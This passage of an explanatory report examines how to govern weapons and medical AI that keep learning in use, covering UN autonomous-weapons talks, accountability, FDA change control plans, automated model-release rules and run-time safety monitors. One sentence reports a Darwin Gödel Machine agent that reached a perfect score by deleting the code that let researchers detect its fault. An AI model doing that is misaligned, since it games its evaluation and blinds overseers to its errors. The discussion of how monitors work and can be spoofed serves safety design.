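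These provisions don't clearly cover the weapon that learned to look for netting. If its mission parameters are "attack military lorries on this road today", the new cue changes none of them. The provision on legal review fits better, because the cue affects how the weapon identifies targets. But the draft doesn't specify whether a weapon's own learning counts as a modification, or whether the review must happen before the weapon attacks again.

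The experts argued over this provision at their last session, in September 2026. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Russia wanted to delete the sub-paragraph on modifications because the idea of a legal review already covered them. Pakistan replied that reviewing modifications mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Russia's reason supports the view that a modified weapon needs review, but a state could more easily avoid that review if the text did not explicitly require it.

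According to a United Nations transcript of 3 September, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, also replaced terms such as "substantially" with "material", which he considered clearer. "Material" still has no defined threshold, so small daily changes could add up without a review, as they could under the US directive on autonomous weapons.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Hours earlier, Türkiye had stated its interpretation, according to another United Nations transcript. It said that each state would conduct legal reviews under its own obligations, and that the paragraph on mission parameters did not rule out autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, within limits that a person had already authorised. On this reading, a weapon might be allowed to learn new cues for a type of target that its commander had approved.

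Supporters of stricter rules accepted the text with regrets. According to United Nations records, Chile objected that explainability no longer had the same status as predictability, reliability and traceability. At a preparatory meeting later in September, Austria complained of important deletions and last-minute changes, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions.

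The Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

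Existing humanitarian law still applies to autonomous weapons, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes. But the agreed elements do not themselves set a binding limit on learning after activation. Until at least 2028, Article 36 is likely to remain the main treaty duty to assess a learning weapon before using it, and it binds only states that have joined the Protocol.

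### Responsibility for what a weapon learned

Suppose a commander is told on Monday that a drone attacks only four models of military lorry. By Thursday the drone has learned to look for netting, and it kills a farmer in a covered lorry. Under the December draft, states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, and nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. But that doesn't settle which person, if any, is at fault for the farmer's death.

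The state is the easiest to hold responsible, because it answers for violations by its armed forces even if nobody can show that a particular commander was to blame. But some reasonable mistakes do not violate humanitarian law, so the state might deny that the farmer's death was a violation.

The commander's legal position depends largely on what they knew or could have found out. Kwik describes a "genuine accident" as a failure that occurs despite all feasible precautions, or one that nobody could foresee despite due diligence. The commander may have had no way to foresee the netting cue in particular, but they could foresee that a weapon designed to learn would change after the briefing.

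Blame therefore depends partly on the terms of the weapon's approval. If reviewers had approved the drone for three days of learning and the commander had launched it on the fourth, the commander would be easier to blame. If the briefing had set no time limit, more of the responsibility would seem to lie with the people who approved the weapon and prepared the briefing, although a court might not hold any of them criminally liable. A better briefing would explain what the drone did on Monday, what it could learn and when its approval expired.

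A second death would be harder to excuse because the danger would already be known. In Kwik's clothing example, several platoons report similar incidents during a month-long operation. Kwik argues that once the first report reaches headquarters, the spirit of humanitarian law requires forces to take feasible steps to prevent a repeat. A commander who never received a warning might still have a good defence, but headquarters would not if it had failed to send one.

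Investigators would also need the version of the software that made the mistake. In the September talks, Pakistan argued that individual accountability and effective investigation are impossible if a weapon's behaviour cannot be traced and explained. Tracing is especially difficult for an attack drone that destroys itself on impact, because it may destroy the only copy of its latest weights. A network with 21 million weights, the size of the image model on the LINC robot, takes up about 84 megabytes if each weight uses four bytes. Sending a full copy over a one-megabit-per-second link would take about 11 minutes. The drone could send only the weights that had changed, but jamming might block even that. Investigators would then have only Monday's version, which might correctly identify the farmer's lorry as civilian.

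## Setting limits on change: pre-approved change plans and run-time monitors

Testers, lawyers and investigators would find a weapon that changes itself easier to assess if it could change only within limits agreed beforehand. Medical regulators already use pre-approved change plans for this purpose. A plan states what changes a system may undergo and how the manufacturer will test each one, and the regulator accepts it along with the product. If a system changes too quickly for anyone to test each version, engineers can add a run-time monitor, a separate and simpler component that watches the system in use and switches to a safe fallback when the system nears a limit.

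### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to authorise any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers skip this step if the change follows a plan that the agency has already authorised. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts:

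1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make.
2. **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will develop, test and release each change, and what results count as a pass.
3. **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

Under the 2024 edition of the same FDA guidance, the description should state how often changes will happen, whether people or software will install them, and whether every device will get the same ones. If software installs them, the agency suggests limiting how far the changes can go. Test data must be separate from training data and should generally come from different hospitals or clinics.

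Manufacturers should also compare each new version with both the original device and the version immediately before it. This would catch gradual drift that testers might miss under Directive 3000.09.

If a new version fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release that version. It may test again only if the cause of the failure is unrelated to the plan. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may be unable to sell the device legally.

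One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain it to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects nearly as many emergencies. A version that passes can go straight into use. If the retrained software could also predict emergencies, the manufacturer would need a new authorisation to offer this, because the plan contained no test for predictions. A military plan could set the same limit. A classifier that got better at recognising tanks could return to service, but one that had also begun to recognise lorries would need a new approval.

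### Releasing a sepsis model by rule

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, built software that makes such release decisions automatically. They tried it on a model that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using stored hospital records. After each retraining, the software measured the new model's sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it detected) and specificity (the share of other patients it correctly cleared) on a fixed set of 4,067 patients. It also calculated a drift score from 0 to 1, which shows how far the newest data differs from earlier data. It then applied these rules in order:

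1. Reject the model if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
2. Send it to clinicians for review if its sensitivity is below 0.66, its specificity is below 0.60, or its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below the original model's 0.723.
3. Approve it conditionally if the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

A separate alarm sounds if the model already in use appears to be at risk. The first five retrainings used more patients from the same hospital, and all of them passed. The researchers designed the next five to trigger different decisions. The table shows five of the ten:

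| Retraining | New data or problem | Sensitivity | Drift score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | More patients from the same hospital | 0.753 | 0.000 | Approve |
| 6th | Patients from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.412 | Approve conditionally |
| 7th | Contaminated training data | 0.702 | 0.000 | Clinical review |
| 8th | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | 1.000 | Approve, with alarm |
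| 10th | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 1.000 | Reject, with alarm |

The software approved the eighth model even though it was slightly less sensitive than the seventh, which went to review. Without the alarm, the rules would have sent the eighth to clinicians too. Afdideh and colleagues argue that a risk to the released model strengthens the case for deploying the new one. That may be reasonable in a hospital, but if a jammer used the same rule, an enemy might transmit a burst of unusual signals, which could set off the alarm and get a worse model released without review.

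The experiment shows that the software applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules are good. The thresholds were illustrative, and the researchers created most of the test problems themselves. In a more realistic test, they checked whether the drift score could distinguish one real hospital from another. At the 0.30 threshold, it gave no false alarms but detected the change of hospital in only 11% of batches of 200 patients. It needed batches of 500 to detect it every time.

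### How many devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, studied AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of 794 devices (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan. Eglovitch does not say how many of the 43 learn in use, but probably few or none do, since Afdideh and colleagues describe AI devices on the market as generally locked, meaning their models stay fixed between controlled updates.

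Under one such plan, the manufacturer of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease, retrained a locked model and tested it on patients whose data had not been used in training. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original and do no worse in subgroups of patients. In military terms, this is retraining between missions, with the test agreed in advance. The medical plans therefore provide good evidence that a regulator can approve a series of updates at once, but almost no evidence about approving a system that learns while it works.

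### European law and aviation

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. A high-risk AI system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning after release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider defined it in advance and documented it for the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be. A definition such as "the model will adapt to local patients" would cover almost any change. A list of permitted settings would be much easier to check.

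These plans also cover only changes that a manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* calls this a problem for innovative devices, and reports that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell fixed models instead. Britain's device law does not yet include such plans, but the country's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, supports their use, according to its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*.

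None of these rules binds armed forces. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European defence ministry could adopt change plans but does not have to.

The US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. The operator of a learning system would have to keep showing that the system is safe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's proposed ban on learning during operations would avoid the need for this.

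### How a run-time monitor works

A change plan is no help with a controller that revises its settings 20 times a second. With a run-time monitor, engineers don't have to trust the adaptive controller. They rely on a simple fallback controller, such as one that brakes to a stop, and on a rule for switching to it. Both stay fixed, so engineers can verify them once. Several times a second, the monitor goes through these steps:

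1. It measures the vehicle's position and speed.
2. It receives the adaptive controller's next command but does not yet pass it on.
3. It calculates the worst position and speed the vehicle could reach before the fallback could take effect, and checks whether the fallback could still keep the vehicle within the limit from there.
4. If so, it passes on the command. If not, it gives control to the fallback.

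The third step is the most important because a monitor that waited until the vehicle crossed the limit would act too late. The fallback controller should also keep control until the vehicle is well inside the limit again, or the two controllers might switch back and forth every fraction of a second.

Suppose a robotic truck is driving straight towards a boundary that it must not cross. Its speed is v, its greatest possible acceleration is p, and the fallback can brake at a rate of at least b. The time between a measurement and the start of braking is τ. In the worst case, the adaptive controller accelerates as hard as it can for the whole of that time. The truck then needs a distance of

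d = vτ + pτ²/2 + (v + pτ)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the truck covers before braking starts, and the third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The monitor must switch while the truck is still at least d from the boundary.

At 10 metres per second, with p at 2 m/s², b at 4 m/s² and τ at half a second, the truck covers 5.25 metres before it brakes and reaches 11 metres per second. It then needs 121/8, or about 15.1 metres, to stop. The monitor must therefore act about 20.4 metres from the boundary. The table shows how this changes with speed and braking:

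| Speed | Guaranteed braking | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 4 m/s² | 20.4 m |
| 20 m/s | 4 m/s² | 65.4 m |
| 10 m/s | 2 m/s² | 35.5 m |

The last row shows the method's main weakness. If mud or damage halves the truck's braking but the monitor is still set for 4 m/s², it will switch at 20.4 metres and the truck will cross the boundary by about 15 metres. Adaptive control is most useful on damaged vehicles, which are also the most likely to invalidate the fallback's guarantee. Engineers can assume weak brakes from the start, but the monitor will then interrupt a truck that brakes normally more often. They could also have the truck estimate its braking, as the LINC boats estimated the forces on them, but the monitor would then depend on a value that changes in use.

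Aircraft need a different fallback because most can't stop in the air. A jet flying at 200 metres per second with a maximum sideways acceleration of 30 m/s² has a minimum turning radius of about 1.3 km. If it is heading straight for a border, the monitor must start the turn at least that far away, plus the distance the jet covers during any delay.

The adaptive part must also be unable to alter the monitor. One Darwin Gödel Machine agent got a perfect score by deleting the code that let researchers detect its fault. That agent wrote code and did not control a vehicle, but the same risk applies to any monitor that shares editable software with the system it checks. A monitor on separate hardware, with sole control of the connection to the motors, would be much safer.

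### The Navy's rotating digits

Stopping distance follows from measurements and simple physics, but whether an image classifier is still accurate does not. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, tried to monitor one. They work for the US Navy and eventually want to track what happens on the decks of aircraft carriers automatically. Their design combines several parts:

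- A group of small neural networks classifies each image. Each network has a reserved set of weights and an active set that can learn.
- A manager combines their answers, giving more weight to networks that appear more trustworthy on that image.
- A shift detector tries to reproduce each image. It was trained on the original data, so a poor copy suggests that the image is unfamiliar.
- A monitor compares the trust scores with the requirements and runs a stored test set to check for catastrophic forgetting. It can warn users, start retraining or shut the system down.
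- A retraining component groups uncertain images and uses them to update the networks.

The active weights replace the reserved ones only if three conditions are all met. A person must approve the change, unless the operators have switched that requirement off. The active weights must meet the safety and performance standards. The reserved weights must either fail those standards or, if the operators have chosen to maximise performance, score worse than the active ones.

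The experiments used handwritten digits instead of ships, and the researchers rotated the digits to imitate changing conditions. A network trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees correctly classified all the digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. The shift detector's copies of the digits also got worse as the digits differed more from its training data, which is good evidence that the detector can detect this kind of change without labels.

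Retraining made no significant difference when the digits changed quickly, but when they changed slowly, retraining with rapid replacement of old data kept accuracy higher and extended the range of angles the system could handle. The monitor correctly warned that versions with slow replacement or no retraining had fallen below the requirements.

Goodman and colleagues conclude that the design extended the safe working range, but the evidence for this is thin. They ran each learning test only three times. Their "quick" data changed by 10 degrees per step and their "slow" data by 5 to 20, so it is unclear how quickly conditions can change before the system fails to keep up. They also left to later experiments the parts that predict future performance and certify the system.

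A deeper limitation is that the monitor has to use trust scores as a substitute for accuracy, because the system has no correct labels for live images. The two were correlated in the tests, but a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. The system could adapt if a ship's crew changed the paint on an aircraft gradually, but an enemy is more likely to introduce a new disguise overnight. That is closer to the quick test, in which learning didn't help.

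### Which changes a military plan could cover

A change plan would suit routine military updates whose results engineers can check. For instance, it could let a depot retrain a drone's classifier on new images of 12 listed vehicle types, provided the new version missed no more vehicles and misidentified no more civilian ones than either the original or the previous version. Updates to maintenance software would be even easier to pre-approve.

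The plan's tests would be less informative against an enemy trying to make them out of date. A hospital sees new patients every day and usually learns what was wrong with them, whereas an armed force has recordings of what the enemy did last month and may never learn what its own drones missed. A plan therefore needs test data that resembles what the enemy will do next month, which engineers can only approximate with simulated jamming, invented disguises and the most recent recordings.

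Afdideh and colleagues' second case, a model that outlines brain tumours on scans, shows how hard it is to choose that data. The model is scored on how well its outline overlaps with an expert's. After the seventh retraining, it scored 0.742 on a fixed test set and the software released it, then rejected the next five versions because they scored lower on that set. But on the newest scans at each stage, the eleventh version scored 0.931 and the seventh 0.892, though these scores are not strictly comparable because the scans differed. In a war, a fixed test set could block a model that had improved against the current enemy, while a changing one could let through a model that had got worse against an earlier enemy. A military plan would need both sets, and a person would have to decide which loss of performance to accept when they gave conflicting results.

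Automatic release adds a statistical problem. Suppose that a test wrongly passes 5% of bad models and that a unit retrains its model every week. If every candidate is bad, the chance that at least one passes within a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter when there are many. Reusing the same test images every week would make the problem worse, because developers would gradually fit the model to them.

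### What a monitor can measure

Run-time monitors transfer well to defence when the vehicle can measure the quantity being limited. A monitor can keep a drone above a minimum altitude, below a maximum speed or inside a geographic boundary, whatever the adaptive controller has learned. It could also block a jammer from transmitting on prohibited frequencies. On the X-15, a monitor might have switched off the adaptive system when the tail began to swing at its maximum speed.

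But the monitor relies on measurements, and an enemy can interfere with some of them. If jamming makes a truck's position uncertain by 30 metres, the monitor in the earlier example must act 50.4 metres from the boundary instead of 20.4. An enemy who sends false navigation signals might make the truck cross the boundary without the monitor detecting it, or make the truck stop when it is still far from the boundary.

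A monitor that checks whether a target is lawful is much harder to write. To check that a lorry is military, the monitor would have to recognise military lorries, which is the same task the classifier performs. It would also need to assess whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians, which depends on the value of the target and who is nearby.

Engineers can instead monitor simpler limits, such as where a weapon may fire, for how long and how many times. These limits reduce the harm that a wrongly learned cue could do, but every target the weapon attacks inside the permitted area could still be the wrong one. The safe fallback is also less obvious for a weapon than for a vehicle, which can brake. Holding fire is usually the safe choice for an attack drone, but if a ship's defences hold fire against an incoming missile, the crew may die.

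### Rolling back, keeping records and forbidding learning

If a bad update gets through, the quickest repair is to restore the previous version. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria and a plan for doing this. A vehicle that carries both versions could switch within seconds, and the Navy's reserved weights would make this fairly simple. But the older version may have been replaced because the enemy had learned to beat it, and operators would have to remember its weaknesses. Units out of radio contact would also keep the faulty version until someone could reach them.

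Sometimes there is no good version to restore. When the sepsis software rejected the tenth model and raised an alarm, the new model was unsafe and the released one was failing on the new data. A commander in that position would have to withdraw the system or restrict its use, so units need to keep practising their tasks without it.

Restoring a version, or investigating an accident, also requires a record of which version was running. For updates made on the ground, this means storing each file and labelling every result with its version number. For learning in use, the size of the record depends on how much changes. The tracked robot from Caltech and JPL could record its four numbers 20 times a second in about 1.2 megabytes an hour, assuming four bytes per number. A network of 21 million weights that changed as often would produce about 1.7 gigabytes a second. Engineers could instead store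 its starting weights and all the data it learned from, then repeat the learning later, provided that the software gives exactly the same result each time. Keeping these records takes storage and radio time. It also creates a security risk, because an enemy who captures the log can study what the vehicle detected and how it responds.

The strictest option is to forbid learning during use in critical functions, such as choosing targets or releasing weapons. The weapon then keeps making the same errors until its next update, which may take weeks to reach a force cut off from its engineers. A ban could do more harm in flight control, where an adaptive controller might save a damaged aircraft that would otherwise be lost. Allowing learning under a well-tested monitor is probably the better choice there.

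A force that bans changes to its target-recognition classifier during a mission could still let a second copy learn, without any control over the weapon. After landing, engineers would compare the two copies on the same recordings and on reserved test data. They would have a trained candidate sooner, but the vehicle would need enough computing power to train one model while running another. The second copy would also have to learn from its own guesses instead of correct labels.
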